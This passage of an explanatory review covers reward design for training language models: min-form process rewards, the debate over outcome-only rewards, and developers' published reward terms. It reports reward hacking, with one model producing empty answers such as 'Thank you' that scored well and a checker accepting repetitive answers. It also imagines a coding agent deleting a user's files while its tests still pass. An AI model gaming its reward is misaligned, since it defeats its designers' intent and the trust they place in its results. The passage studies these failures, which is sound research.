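The method is less cautious when the designer knows which features the objective depends on. In one version, the designer lists those features, such as speed and the distance between cars, but not their weights. Liu and colleagues tried this version in two tasks, and its worst case over rewards based on the listed features was above zero in both. The worst case fell slightly below zero when they allowed the reward to depend on the true objective's features, including one that the proxy had left out.

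### Scoring a solution by its worst step

For process rewards, part of the problem may lie in how training combines the step scores. The usual method adds them, so ten steps of vague planning scored at 0.5 each total 5, while a complete four-step solution scored at 0.9 per step totals 3.6. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) proposes min-form credit assignment, which values a solution by its lowest-scoring step. The planning then gets 0.5 and the complete solution gets 0.9.

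In one experiment, researchers trained a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters using a learned reward model that scored each step of its solutions. When they added up the scores, training collapsed at training step 25, and by training step 80 the model's average accuracy on five tests had fallen from 39.5% to about 30%. With the min-form, which uses the lowest step score instead of the sum, the best saved version reached 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for outcome rewards alone. Methods with step scores also needed about 30% as many training steps to match the outcome reward's accuracy on one of the tests.

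The min-form delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. Around step 270, a model trained only on step scores learned to give empty or irrelevant answers such as "Thank you", which the reward model scored highly. Adding a check of the final answer on a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the best average accuracy across five tests to 53.3%. Most of that gain came from AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60% to 82.5%. The average on the other four tests rose by only 0.6 points. Still, combining step scores with final-answer checks also produced the best average for both of the other models tested.

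### Are outcomes enough?

Researchers disagree about how much designers should build into a reward once a model can learn from results alone. David Silver and Richard Sutton, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), favour rewards based on measurable effects in the world, such as a person's heart rate or exam results. They argue that if people judge an agent's actions before seeing the consequences, the agent can't discover better methods that its judges fail to recognise. They would still let users influence which measurements the reward uses.

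Wang and colleagues apply their proxy compression hypothesis to rewards that check only the final answer. Such a check can't distinguish sound reasoning from a lucky guess, and they expect this omission to do more harm under stronger optimisation. The problem can also arise when the designer cares only about outcomes, as in the catastrophe that Marklund and colleagues describe.

The best reply from those who favour outcome rewards is that a check that is too narrow should be broadened. A coding model's reward could include hidden tests, or whether the program still works six months later. Step scores and judges' opinions also omit things, and they give the model more to exploit. Experiments by Cheng and colleagues support this, since step scores alone could not keep training stable, but adding checks on a few final answers did.

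The best counterargument is that some harms appear too late to measure or can't be undone. Broader checks can also fail. In another run, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores, and training collapsed within five steps after the answer checker began to accept long, repetitive answers as correct.

Much of this dispute concerns objective terms, since both sides can agree to drop help that a model no longer needs. Where results are easy to check and mistakes are reversible, as in mathematics, improving the outcome check seems better than adding terms. But a coding agent that can delete a user's files needs a penalty for doing so, even if every test still passes.

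### What developers have disclosed

Published training rewards cover more than outcomes. In 2025, DeepSeek described the rules and reward models used to train R1, including a reward for consistent language. Moonshot's 2026 report on Kimi K2.5 describes rule-based outcome rewards for reasoning and agentic tasks, with partial credit in some visual tasks. In counting tasks, for example, the reward depends on how far the answer is from the correct number.

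Moonshot also uses language models to judge qualities such as helpfulness, level of detail and appearance. It adds their scores to verified rewards even for coding agents, so passing tests evidently doesn't cover everything it wants. To make the judges harder to exploit, it gives them several alternative sets of criteria. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise includes a table of the rule-based components of a coding model's reward.

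Outsiders can't judge how much each reward term matters from a list of the terms. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) calls Kimi's reward for dividing work the clearest published example of its type, but adds that Moonshot has not released enough detail about its optimiser, data or ablations (runs with one component removed) for others to reproduce the result. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the two extra rewards were necessary, or whether reducing them to zero improved the final model. To find out whether stronger models need less help, they would need the weight of each term and the same ablations on successive models.
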